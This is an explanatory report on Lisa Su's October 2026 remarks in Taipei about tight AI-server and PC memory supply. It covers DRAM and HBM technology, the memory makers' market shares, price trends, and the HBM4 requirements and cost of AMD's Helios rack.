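# Lisa Su's October 2026 warning on tight supplies of AI server memory and PC memory

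## Memory chips, who makes them and how AMD depends on them

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for PCs, servers and artificial intelligence (AI). On 6 October 2026 its chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters in Taipei that memory for both AI servers and PCs was in tight supply. AMD makes no memory. It buys the memory for AI servers itself, while PC makers usually buy the memory for PCs. The same three companies make most of the world's supply of both types.

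### DRAM, DDR5 and high-bandwidth memory

AI server memory and PC memory are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer. A processor can hold only a little data on its own chip. The rest of what a running program needs sits in DRAM, where the processor can fetch it in well under a millionth of a second. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, and everything in DRAM disappears when the power goes off.

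DDR5 is the current standard type of DRAM for PCs and ordinary servers. Each chip has its own package, and a row of these packages sits on a small circuit board called a module, which plugs into a slot a few centimetres from the processor. Servers use a variant called the RDIMM, which has an extra chip that cleans up the signals so that one processor can drive more memory. A module exchanges data with the processor over 64 wires. At a common DDR5 speed of 6.4 gigabits per second on each wire, the module transfers about 51 gigabytes per second.

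High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same sort of memory cell as DDR5 and is faster mainly because it has far more wires. The maker grinds DRAM chips thin, piles eight, twelve or sixteen of them into a stack, and runs thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. A base chip at the bottom links the DRAM chips to the processor, as the Korean reporter 박 (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. AMD and its larger rival Nvidia use the HBM4 generation in their newest AI systems, and each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections. Samsung's version runs each connection at 11.7 gigabits per second, by 박's account, against at most 9.6 for the previous generation, HBM3E. At that speed, one Samsung HBM4 stack moves about 3 terabytes per second, nearly sixty times as much as the DDR5 module.

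An ordinary circuit board can't carry 2,048 such wires, so the stack has to sit within millimetres of the processor. The assembler bonds the processor chips and several stacks side by side onto a base with very fine wiring, often a slab of silicon. This step, called advanced packaging, produces an AI accelerator, a single component that combines a processor for training and running AI models with its memory. A PC maker that runs out of one brand of DDR5 module can use another, or ship the machine with less memory and let the owner add some later. An accelerator doesn't allow that flexibility. Its HBM has to be on hand at assembly, and the accelerator's designer must have already tested it, because different makers' versions of the same generation are not identical. Samsung, for instance, builds its HBM4 from a newer generation of DRAM chip than its competitors used at first.

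### The three makers

AMD designs its processors but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of AMD's processors. DRAM needs a different production process and comes from a separate industry. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States are by far the largest DRAM makers.

Worldwide DRAM revenue was $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in the trade news site Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Samsung took 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, or 87% together. Most of the rest went to the Chinese maker CXMT, whose share that quarter was put at 9% by another research firm, Counterpoint, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

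The three companies have practically the whole HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, and it may already have passed SK hynix. In October 2026 the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had $8.7 billion of HBM revenue in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based this on South Korean export statistics by region before either company had published its results, so the estimate is a good indication but unconfirmed.

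If Bernstein's numbers are roughly right, HBM would account for only about an eighth of the two Korean makers' DRAM revenue in that quarter, based on TrendForce's totals. The makers earned most of their money in 2026 from ordinary memory.

### How makers sell memory, and why they cannot quickly make more

The spot price of memory is what a trader or small manufacturer pays for chips that are available now, and it can change daily. Large buyers mostly pay a contract price, which they negotiate with the maker, usually for a quarter at a time. Reports that "DRAM prices rose 15%" generally refer to this quarterly contract price. A long-term agreement reserves memory for a buyer for a year or more, often with fixed volumes or prepayment.

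PC makers had agreed with memory makers on how much DRAM they would get in 2026, and the memory makers delivered it quarter by quarter, as the Taiwanese reporter 蘇 (2026) describes in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. But the agreements did not fix the price, which kept rising. Several large American cloud companies got better terms by signing multi-year agreements that limit price increases, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Evertiq reported that such limits covered nearly half of all purchase volumes by the last quarter of 2026.

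When some buyers have a price ceiling, the others bear the increases. TrendForce predicted in July 2026 that further rises in server memory prices would fall mainly on customers without long-term agreements, and on purchases beyond what those agreements covered. This is roughly what happened in the third quarter, when contract prices rose mainly because North American cloud companies ordered more server modules after finalizing their long-term agreements.

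HBM buyers negotiate further ahead. Nvidia began talks with all three makers in May 2025 about its 2026 supply, according to TrendForce research that the trade site I-Connect007 published as *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

High prices normally bring more supply, but in memory this takes years. A chipmaker has to build a factory with almost dust-free air, fill it with machines that also take a long time to arrive, and run trial wafers until enough of the chips on each one work. Even on a mature production line, a wafer takes around three months to go through hundreds of steps. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that all three makers were raising capacity and had new factories coming online, while Counterpoint expected the main new factories to start production only in 2028. Both can be true,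 since a newly opened factory adds little at first. The third-quarter figures suggest that little new supply had arrived by then. Shipments measured in bits grew only about 4%, 凤凰网 reported, while revenue was nearly five times its level a year earlier.

In the meantime, a maker can move to a finer process, which fits more bits on each wafer, or switch capacity from one product to another. Switching is quicker. When SK hynix had trouble with the data signals in its HBM4 and a customer's approval was delayed, it switched part of its HBM4 capacity to DDR5 and low-power memory, according to TrendForce. This flexibility links the two shortages, because a wafer used for HBM can't be used for DDR5, and HBM takes more factory capacity per bit.

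### How the shortage began

In the spring of 2025, memory buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers. I-Connect007 reported that the early prices Nvidia negotiated for its 2026 supply of HBM3E were well below those of 2025. Sellers gained the advantage in the third quarter, as companies installed AI servers faster than expected and the large cloud companies began to stockpile DDR5 and arrange purchases for 2026 and 2027. Memory makers were meanwhile giving their most advanced capacity to server DRAM and HBM, which left less for PCs and phones, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025).

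Memory prices rose faster than market analysts expected, as TrendForce's revised forecasts show. In September 2025, TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. It raised that forecast to 18–23% in late October, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), and to 45–50% in late November, when it published its third-quarter revenue figures (TrendForce, 2025). It also raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%, in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026).

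The last forecasts for each of those two quarters imply that contract prices nearly tripled in six months, which may be somewhat too high. TrendForce later found that Samsung's average selling price rose about 40% in the fourth quarter of 2025, the steepest rise among the three makers, while SK hynix's rose by a percentage in the mid-20s. Those averages include HBM, though, so they are an imperfect check on a forecast for conventional DRAM. Nobody disputes that prices rose. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that industry revenue grew another 59.5% in the second quarter of 2026 while shipments in bits grew only modestly. Higher prices therefore account for nearly all of that growth.

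The shortage hit some buyers harder than others. At the end of 2025, the biggest cloud companies and the leading PC and phone brands had steady stocks, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). But firms that assemble memory modules and firms that build servers for ordinary businesses were in severe difficulty.

When Su spoke in Taipei, memory prices were still rising, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) cites TrendForce's estimate that conventional DRAM contract prices rose 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026 and its forecast of a further 10–15% rise in the fourth. Together, these increases would raise prices by 24–36% in half a year, from levels that were already record highs. TrendForce attributed the slowdown to price ceilings in long-term agreements and to PC and phone makers nearing the limit of what they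 could pay, neither of which increases the supply of memory.

So far, the AI boom has pushed up the price of ordinary memory more than that of HBM. According to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while DDR memory revenue rose by 500%. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and keep general-purpose processors busy as well as accelerators. Cloud companies now install about two accelerators for every general-purpose processor in their AI systems, down from about four, and each additional processor needs its own DRAM.

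### AMD's two exposures

AMD buys the HBM for its Instinct AI accelerators itself, because the memory stacks are part of each accelerator. It has to find suppliers and order the stacks well before it knows exactly how many accelerators it will sell. Higher HBM prices raise AMD's own costs. A shortfall is worse, because AMD cannot ship an accelerator without its full set of stacks.

AMD sells its Ryzen processors for PCs and its Epyc processors for servers without memory. The PC maker, server maker or cloud company usually buys the DDR5 to go with them, so AMD does not bear that cost. A DDR5 shortage could still reduce AMD's sales, because customers who cannot get or afford the memory build fewer machines and need fewer processors.

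The company was worried enough about this in July 2026 to publish advice for server buyers, *Managing the Server Memory Market Challenge of 2026* (2026). AMD wrote that a server that had cost about $25,000 nine months earlier might now be quoted at $35,000 to $40,000, largely without any gain in performance. It urged customers not to delay purchases and to stop buying more memory than their programs use. AMD sells processors, so it has an interest in telling customers not to wait, but the memory quantities it recommends are useful. For a two-processor server that runs many virtual machines, it suggests 2,048 gigabytes. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, that would cost about $31,000. This estimate is rough because the average covers every type of DRAM and server buyers pay for finished modules, but it shows how memory can make up most of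 the price of a server built around AMD's chips.

TrendForce reported that American cloud companies also ran short of server processors in the second quarter of 2026, and the DRAM they had bought for the unfinished machines piled up. It expected processor supply to improve through 2027. But memory makers first indicated that they would supply only 15–20% more server module memory that year, measured in bits, far less than the growth TrendForce projected in server processors. Buyers had already begun switching some systems from 96- or 128-gigabyte modules to 32- or 64-gigabyte ones.

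## What Lisa Su said about memory in Taipei on 6 October 2026

Lisa Su flew into Taiwan on 5 October 2026 and spoke to reporters between meetings around noon the next day, at the door of the Mandarin Oriental hotel in Taipei. She held talks that morning with Foxconn, Quanta, Asus and Acer, according to 吳 (2026) in *超微蘇姿丰訪台密會台積電 證實在台百億美元投資將加碼*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency. The chairmen of Foxconn and Asus, Young Liu and Jonney Shih, came to the hotel in person, as 鍾 reported in *來台鞏固供應鏈！蘇姿丰：產能上升 但未來需求更多* (2026). Foxconn and Quanta build AI servers, while Asus and Acer are best known for PCs, so Su met customers from both of the markets affected by the memory shortage. In the afternoon she went to Hsinchu to see TSMC, and later that day she left for South Korea to meet Samsung and SK hynix.

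Doorstep interviews rarely produce an official transcript, so the only record of this one is what reporters chose to quote. Su seems to have spoken English, since 吳 gives a few of her phrases in English in brackets. The longer Chinese quotations in the Taiwanese press are therefore probably translations.

According to 吳, Su began with the purpose of the trip and then turned to chip supply. She said AMD had expanded output a great deal in 2026, but demand still exceeded supply. AMD was working with TSMC, packaging and testing firms, and makers of substrates (the small boards that chips sit on) to add capacity faster. It would also raise its planned investment in Taiwanese suppliers above the $10 billion it had announced in May. A second report by 吳 (2026), *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要*, covers questions about a possible conflict over Taiwan and about TSMC's American factories. In that report,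 Su added that AMD now planned three to five years ahead with its suppliers, and that Helios, its new rack-sized AI system, had started shipping on schedule in the third quarter.

Memory was a small part of what Su said. Most reporters focused on AMD's need for more processors and its plan to spend more in Taiwan to get them. Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026), for example, led with the investment.

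### Her words on memory

Su said AMD was working closely with memory chipmakers to secure sufficient supplies, according to a paraphrase in AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026), a Reuters report. This is the clearest account of what she said about memory that day. The report does not distinguish between HBM and PC memory, or quote her calling either one short.

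The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN gave memory more emphasis. Its headline, *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* (2026), translates roughly as "Memory is too scarce! 'She' confirms it: capacity must be planned five years ahead." That wording is the headline writer's. The article's summary is milder and close to the Reuters version, with AMD working with its suppliers to make sure both production capacity and memory would be in place. In 吳's account, Su made the remark about planning up to five years ahead when asked about technology companies building their own chip factories, and she was referring to capacity in general.

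MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026) quotes Su directly as saying that "memory is overall supply-constrained." MarketWatch took the quotation from press conferences on consecutive days in Taipei and Seoul, but doesn't say which one. The publication time doesn't show which it was either, because the article appeared on the evening of 7 October, Korean time, after she had spoken in both cities.

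Su somewhat more likely made the remark about memory in Taipei than in Seoul. MarketWatch published it alongside two other quotations, one of which, that AI is "incredibly good for the world", matches almost word for word what AsiaOne reports her saying in Taipei. The remark is also missing from *리사 수 AMD CEO "한국 게이머는 세계 최고…삼성·SK와 3~5년 내다본다"* (권, 2026), a Korean reporter's long account of the questions she took in Seoul. And SETN published its headline about scarce memory in the early hours of 7 October, before that Seoul session, so at least one journalist had understood from the Taipei interview that memory was short. But the quotation could still come from Seoul, because executives repeat themselves from one city to the next, and 권 was selecting and translating Su's answers.

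None of these accounts has a separate sentence from Su about PC memory. The usual summary of her visit, that she described both HBM and PC memory as constrained, is a paraphrase based largely on the word "overall". It's probably fair, because someone who meant only HBM would have little reason to add that word, and she had just come from meetings with two PC brands. Still, it doesn't show how short she thought PC memory was compared with HBM, or how long she expected the shortage to last.

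Her quotable remarks about HBM come from Seoul, where she sounded much less worried. According to 권, she told reporters there that AMD had begun shipping its MI455X accelerators and Helios systems, all with HBM4, and was getting great support from both Samsung and SK hynix.

Su also met Acer in Taipei. Its chairman, Jason Chen, had said shortly before her visit that memory was not short across the board, according to SETN's *宏碁陳俊聖吐「記憶體沒很缺」！專家警告1事*. He pointed to new supply from Chinese makers and expected Acer's memory costs to fall in 2027. 葉育碩, a financial commentator in the same article, thought that DDR5 and some other types were still tight but that "short of everything" was too simple. That is a reason for caution about the word "overall", because a PC maker that can use older or Chinese-made memory has options that a buyer of HBM4 doesn't have. But DDR5 prices have so far gone against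 Chen's optimism. DIGITIMES's *DDR5價格連9月漲、較2025年底已翻倍 PC供應鏈卡在HBM排擠效應* (2026) reported in early November that the price had risen for nine months in a row and had doubled since the end of 2025.

### The promise of more chips in 2027

Su was firmer about the supply of AMD's own processors, both general-purpose processors (CPUs) and the graphics processors (GPUs) it sells as AI accelerators. She said AMD had been able to raise its supply during 2026, and AsiaOne quotes her as saying "we're going to substantially increase our supply in 2027."

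She gave no volume, no price and no date by which supply would catch up with demand. "Substantially" could mean a quarter more chips or twice as many. The Chinese-language reports add no figure either. 凤凰网's *AMD苏姿丰落地中国台湾会见供应链和客户* (2026), a digest of Taiwanese coverage, has the same promise of a large increase in 2027. (It also gives the Taiwan investment as 10 billion New Taiwan dollars instead of 10 billion US dollars, an error of about thirtyfold, so it is not a good source for details.)

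AMD had already made a similar promise when Su was in Taipei on 22 May. Reuters' *Lisa Su Doubles Down on Taiwan Capacity as Global CPU Market Tightens* (2026) reported then that AMD expected its supply to grow every quarter in 2026 and planned significantly more for 2027 and beyond. That statement was about CPUs, whereas the October one also covered GPUs. Su gave no numbers either time, so it is impossible to tell from her words alone whether AMD's plan for 2027 grew over the summer.

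AsiaOne paraphrased Su as saying that AMD was still working to secure enough memory for those extra chips.

### What she had said earlier in 2026

Su had been talking about the effects of the memory shortage since at least February, when AMD published its results for the last quarter of 2025. She expected the PC market to be "down a bit" in 2026, according to TechRadar's *'Our focus areas are enterprise... and just continuing to grow'*. She said AMD's own PC business could still grow because it would focus on business customers and more expensive machines. This was a sensible plan at the time, because if memory adds a few hundred dollars to the price of a PC, the buyer of a cheap laptop is more likely to give up the purchase than the buyer of an expensive one. It also mattered to AMD's revenue, since the PC and gaming segment had brought in $3.9 billion that quarter, against $5.4 billion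 from data centres.

On AMD's first-quarter earnings call in May, Su said the company had "secured enough supply to certainly meet and exceed our targets." Investors had worried that AMD, as the smaller competitor, would lose out to others in competing for HBM supply. She also acknowledged that the memory market was tight and that AMD was paying more for some of its memory. She expected higher component costs to weaken demand for PCs and gaming hardware in the second half of the year.

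Her best-known remark from the May visit to Taipei, "the CPU market is tight", was about a shortage of processors. They had sold far better than anyone in the industry had predicted a year earlier, and she proposed adding manufacturing and packaging capacity. Reuters' report of that visit doesn't mention memory supply, so it gives no reason to read the remark as an early version of the October warning.

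Then in late July she said that AMD's formal contract to buy HBM4 from Samsung was almost complete, as reported in DIGITIMES's *超微與三星HBM4大單即將落地？* (2026).

Over time, these statements changed more on PCs than on HBM. From May to October Su was consistently confident that AMD would get its HBM, but the outlook for PCs got worse and kept worsening after her trip. *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’* (Roach, 2026) reports that by early December AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, expected the company's PC revenue to fall over the following year. He said weaker PC sales would at least leave more memory for servers. In February Su had expected AMD's PC business to grow even as the market shrank. Papermaster's forecast covers a different period, so it doesn't directly contradict hers, but AMD no longer expected to avoid the market's decline.

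### Does "constrained" in October contradict "secured" in May?

Su's October warning mostly does not contradict what she said in May. In May she was talking about AMD's share of the memory supply, while the phrase MarketWatch quoted in October is about the whole market. A market can be very short while one buyer has all it needs because it reserved its share early. Su had made both points on the May call, describing the market as tight and AMD as well supplied. She did much the same in October, if the MarketWatch quotation is read alongside her praise for Samsung and SK hynix in Seoul.

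The two statements don't overlap on PC memory. PC makers mostly buy their own DDR5, so nothing AMD reserved in May would have protected them from tight supplies in October.

The harder part is HBM for 2027. If AMD had enough in May, it isn't obvious why its chief executive was still working to secure supplies five months later. One possible reason is that the plan had grown. Suppose a company reserves memory for 100 accelerators when its target is 90. It can truthfully say that it has enough to exceed its target. If strong demand then leads it to raise the target to 120, the same reservation leaves it 20 short, although no supplier has broken a promise. (These numbers are invented, since AMD hasn't published the real ones.)

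There is some evidence that this happened. Su said in Taipei that AMD was raising its investment in Taiwanese suppliers because demand had jumped, which suggests that it planned to build more chips than before. Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reported that she had gone to South Korea to secure additional HBM. The word "additional" is consistent with AMD already having a reservation and wanting a larger one, but it is a journalist's description of her purpose. Su herself spoke more vaguely of a broader partnership.

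A simpler possibility is that the two statements were about different years. The May quotation gives no date for "our targets". Investors on a first-quarter call would naturally have thought of 2026, when Helios was due to start shipping. By October Su was talking mainly about 2027 and later. If so, AMD could have had all the HBM it needed for 2026 and still have had to buy most of its supply for 2027.

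The May arrangements may not have been final. In March AMD and Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding, and AMD named Samsung as its priority supplier of HBM4 for the MI455X, according to Herald Economy's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026). Such a memorandum usually records what two companies intend to do and doesn't oblige them to trade a fixed amount. If the formal contract was still only "almost complete" in late July, then "secured" in May can't have meant that AMD had a finished contract with Samsung for all of its HBM4, and investors who read it that way were mistaken. The word was reasonable if the companies had already settled the volumes and left the price and other terms for later, and optimistic if they hadn't.

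The tight market made any late increase difficult. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering smaller or older HBM stacks for its future Rubin Ultra accelerator, partly because it expected DRAM to stay scarce. Some of the options use eight DRAM chips per stack instead of the planned twelve. If AMD's much larger rival was considering redesigning a flagship product because of the shortage, AMD could hardly count on finding spare HBM. Buyers had also reportedly reserved much of the DRAM due to be made in 2027, according to Notebookcheck's *AI demand could leave PC makers fighting over shrinking DRAM supply*. A company that booked early benefits from this, but it has to compete for whatever is left if it later decides to build more than it booked for.

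On 6 October Su said Helios was shipping on schedule. A cut or delay in AMD's 2026 accelerator shipments for lack of memory would have been the clearest sign of a real contradiction.

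## How much HBM4 a Helios rack needs

A Helios rack holds 72 MI455X accelerators and about 31 terabytes (TB) of HBM4. Su launched Helios in San Francisco on 23 July 2026, in the keynote recorded in AMD's *AAI 2026*. Fast links let the accelerators read one another's memory, so a single AI model can run across the whole rack.

AMD's product page describes Helios as a blueprint that server makers use to build racks under their own brands. AMD supplies the accelerators with the HBM4 already inside, so it has to obtain that memory whichever company sells the rack.

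A Helios rack also needs ordinary memory. AMD's technical blog lists 18 Epyc processors and up to 36 TB of DDR5 per rack, or up to 2 TB per processor. A fully equipped Helios therefore contains more DDR5 than HBM4, and its builder is exposed to both shortages Su was asked about.

### From one accelerator to a full rack

Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes (GB) of HBM4, which it can read at 23.3 TB per second, according to AMD's white paper on the design. Multiplying by 72 gives the rack:

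- 72 × 432 GB = 31,104 GB, or about 31 TB
- 72 × 23.3 TB per second = 1,678 TB per second, or about 1.7 petabytes per second

AMD publishes the same totals, apart from rounding. Some articles, such as EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*, still give an older, lower bandwidth of 1.4 petabytes per second, or 19.4 TB per second for each accelerator.

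The product page also lists 12 stacks per accelerator, so each stack holds 36 GB. TechRadar's *AMD gets ready for Nvidia's Vera Rubin and 2026* derived the same stack size from Micron's numbers before the launch. A rack of 72 accelerators needs 12 × 72 = 864 stacks.

AMD's specifications don't list the number of DRAM chips in a stack. Twelve is by far the most likely number, because twelve 3 GB chips make 36 GB. A stack of eight would need 4.5 GB chips and a stack of sixteen would need 2.25 GB chips, and neither is a common size. With twelve chips per stack, one rack uses 10,368 DRAM chips, plus 864 base chips.

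The 31,104 GB of HBM4 in a Helios rack equals the memory in 1,944 laptops with 16 GB each. The factory capacity used to make it would have produced memory for even more laptops, because HBM takes more capacity per bit than laptop memory.

### Why a large model needs so much fast memory

An AI language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the weights again for each token. So the memory has to be large enough to hold the weights and fast enough to deliver them many times per second.

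Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an older model, but it is a convenient example because its design is public. Its 405 billion weights take up about 203 GB when stored at 4 bits each, the most compact format the MI455X supports. An MI455X could read all of them in 8.7 milliseconds, so it could produce at most 115 tokens per second for one user. AMD's previous accelerator, the MI355X, reads 8 TB per second and could produce at most about 40. These limits account only for memory speed, but designers pay for HBM because its speed raises them, even though DDR5 would hold the same data.

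Besides the weights, memory has to hold intermediate results for every token so far in a running conversation, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Engineers call these results the key-value cache, or KV cache. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per token in each one. At 2 bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 52 GB.

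The weights leave about 85 GB free on an accelerator with 288 GB, enough for one such conversation, and about 229 GB free on one with 432 GB, enough for four. Because the weights take the same space on both, 50% more memory gives 2.7 times as much room for users. One software partner quoted on AMD's keynote slides reported that 432 GB "handles 3x more concurrent users". The claim is believable if the comparison system, which isn't identified on the slide, had 288 GB.

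Serving several users at once also uses memory bandwidth more efficiently, because the processor can read the weights once and use them to compute every user's next token.

Newer models change these proportions. Many compress the KV cache heavily, which reduces the memory per conversation. Many also use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model has far more weights in total but uses only a fraction of them for each token. This reduces computation and memory reads but doesn't save much capacity, because the next token may need different weights and all of them have to be quickly accessible. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, more than one MI455X can hold, and AMD designed Helios for models of that size and larger.

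### Helios compared with Vera Rubin and the MI355X

Nvidia's competing rack, Vera Rubin, also has 72 accelerators. Each Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4 in its initial version and reads up to 22 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The MI355X also has 288 GB, but of the older HBM3E. AMD sells it mainly in servers of eight, so 72 of them would fill nine servers. In the table, Rubin's stack count assumes that Nvidia also uses 36 GB stacks, and the last three rows are calculated by multiplication.

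| | AMD MI355X | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of HBM | HBM3E | HBM4 | HBM4 |
| HBM per accelerator | 288 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Bandwidth per accelerator | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| HBM per 72 accelerators | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | 31.1 TB |
| Stacks per 72 accelerators | 576 | 576 | 864 |
| Bandwidth per 72 accelerators | 0.58 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s | 1.68 PB/s |

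Each memory stack holds 36 GB in both the MI355X and the MI455X, so all of the MI455X's extra capacity comes from added stacks. Switching to the MI455X would require AMD to buy 50% more stacks even if it sold the same number of accelerators. AMD also can't use leftover HBM3E in the new accelerator, because HBM4 has twice as many data connections per stack.

AMD says the larger memory is for bigger models, longer conversations and more users per accelerator. It probably had a competitive reason too. On AMD's slides, Helios beats Vera Rubin by 50% in HBM capacity, but by only 15% in peak calculating speed and 6% in memory bandwidth. A smaller rival can gain a capacity advantage by buying more memory stacks, and a customer whose model doesn't fit on a Rubin will notice the difference immediately.

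In a shortage, using 12 stacks per accelerator reduces the number of accelerators AMD can build. With 864,000 stacks, it can build 72,000, while an eight-stack design would allow 108,000.

AMD does seem to have eased one requirement, the speed of each stack. Dividing the MI455X's bandwidth by its 12 stacks and by the 2,048 connections on each gives about 7.6 gigabits per second per connection. That is slightly below the 8 gigabits in the industry standard for HBM4, and well below the 11.7 at which Samsung's version can run. Nvidia's Rubin gets nearly the same bandwidth from eight stacks, so each connection has to run at about 10.7. Faster stacks are harder to make, and some that are too slow for Nvidia could presumably still meet AMD's needs, which would give AMD access to supply that Nvidia can't use. Neither AMD nor the memory makers have confirmed that this happens, and stacks have to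 meet other requirements besides speed.

### What a missing stack holds up

The MI455X combines twelve processor and connection chips with the twelve HBM4 stacks. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* calls it the largest chip ever built with CoWoS-L, TSMC's advanced packaging method. Because the assembler bonds the stacks in place, AMD can't ship an accelerator until it has all twelve.

AMD could in theory sell a version with fewer stacks. Nvidia did something similar with its H100, which has positions for six stacks and normally uses five. But customers ordered 432 GB and planned their software around it, and a rack whose accelerators had different amounts of memory would be awkward to run. AMD would also have to test and price the smaller version as a separate product.

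A missing HBM4 stack can delay an accelerator that costs far more than the stack. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit, a 36 GB stack would cost about $550. HBM4 may well cost more than the average, but even at twice that price a stack would cost about $1,100. A $5 million rack, the low end of press estimates, works out to about $69,000 for each accelerator in it.

An unqualified stack is no more use to AMD than a missing one. Qualification is the process by which an accelerator designer approves one maker's memory for one product. AMD hasn't published its own procedure for HBM4, but the usual steps in the industry are these:

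1. The memory maker tests its stacks and sends samples to the designer.
2. The designer checks that data arrives without errors on all 2,048 connections at the required speed, and that the stack stays within its limits for power and heat.
3. The assembler bonds samples to real processor chips, and the designer tests the complete accelerator. A stack that worked alone can fail here. It now sits beside a very hot processor, and DRAM loses its charge faster as it warms up.
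4. Finished accelerators run for weeks under heat and heavy load, to bring out faults that appear only with time.
5. The designer confirms that stacks from normal mass production behave like the samples.

A substantial change to the DRAM chip or base chip means repeating at least some of this. Approval doesn't carry over from one maker to another, so AMD can't replace a late Samsung delivery with SK hynix stacks unless it has already qualified those.

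The standard has to be high because the assembler usually can't replace a bad stack after bonding. If 1% of stacks failed at that point (an invented figure), about 92% of accelerators with eight stacks would have all their memory working, compared with about 89% of those with twelve. One bad stack in a twelve-stack accelerator could waste the processor chips and the eleven good stacks.

A qualification delay can also reduce HBM4 supply, as it did when SK hynix moved part of its capacity to other memory.

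AMD has begun shipping the MI455X, so at least one maker's HBM4 must have passed its tests. Samsung is the most likely candidate, since AMD named it the priority supplier for this accelerator.

### What a rack costs

AMD publishes no price for Helios, so the only estimates come from the trade press. DIGITIMES's *超微AI機架Helios估500萬美元起 高出Vera Rubin約4成* (2026) reported in July that AMD had sharply raised the price to an estimated $5 million or more, about 40% above Vera Rubin's. Two days earlier, *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse With MI455X* (Mujtaba, 2026) had estimated $5–5.5 million. Both figures may well come from the same source, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

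If DIGITIMES is right about the price gap, a Vera Rubin rack costs around $3.6 million. It would then cost about $172,000 per terabyte of HBM4, compared with about $161,000 for Helios. That similarity doesn't mean the memory accounts for the difference in price.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with AMD's marketing. In its keynote slides, AMD promises up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, but shows Helios only 10–15% ahead in tokens per second per accelerator. A rack that is 15% faster than Vera Rubin and 40% more expensive produces about 18% fewer tokens per dollar of purchase price. To produce 30% more at that speed, it would have to be about 12% cheaper than Vera Rubin. Perhaps the press estimates are too high, AMD counts electricity and other running costs, or the 30% comes from a favourable case. Until a customer discloses what it paid, $5 million is best treated as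 a rough guide.

Memory's share of that price is even less certain, because AMD doesn't break down its costs. At Counterpoint's average price, the 248,832 gigabits of HBM4 in one rack would cost about $470,000, or a little over 9% of $5 million. The full 36 TB of DDR5 would add about $550,000, bringing the total to roughly a fifth of the rack's price. The actual HBM4 cost could easily be double that estimate, since the average covers every kind of DRAM and AMD negotiates its own prices. The $5 million also may not include the maximum amount of DDR5.

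### Orders and shipments so far

AMD said at its July launch that Helios was already in production. Shipments would start by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Su said in Taipei that they had started on time. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, supported this, reporting on 4 November that AMD had highlighted the first revenue shipments of Helios on its next earnings call. So the memory shortage did not stop the first racks from shipping in the third quarter.

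StorageReview reported that AMD names OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies adopting Helios. Microsoft was an early adopter, and *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026) described its deployment in July. But "adopting" could mean anything from a trial rack to a whole data centre, so the list is little help in estimating how much HBM4 AMD needs.

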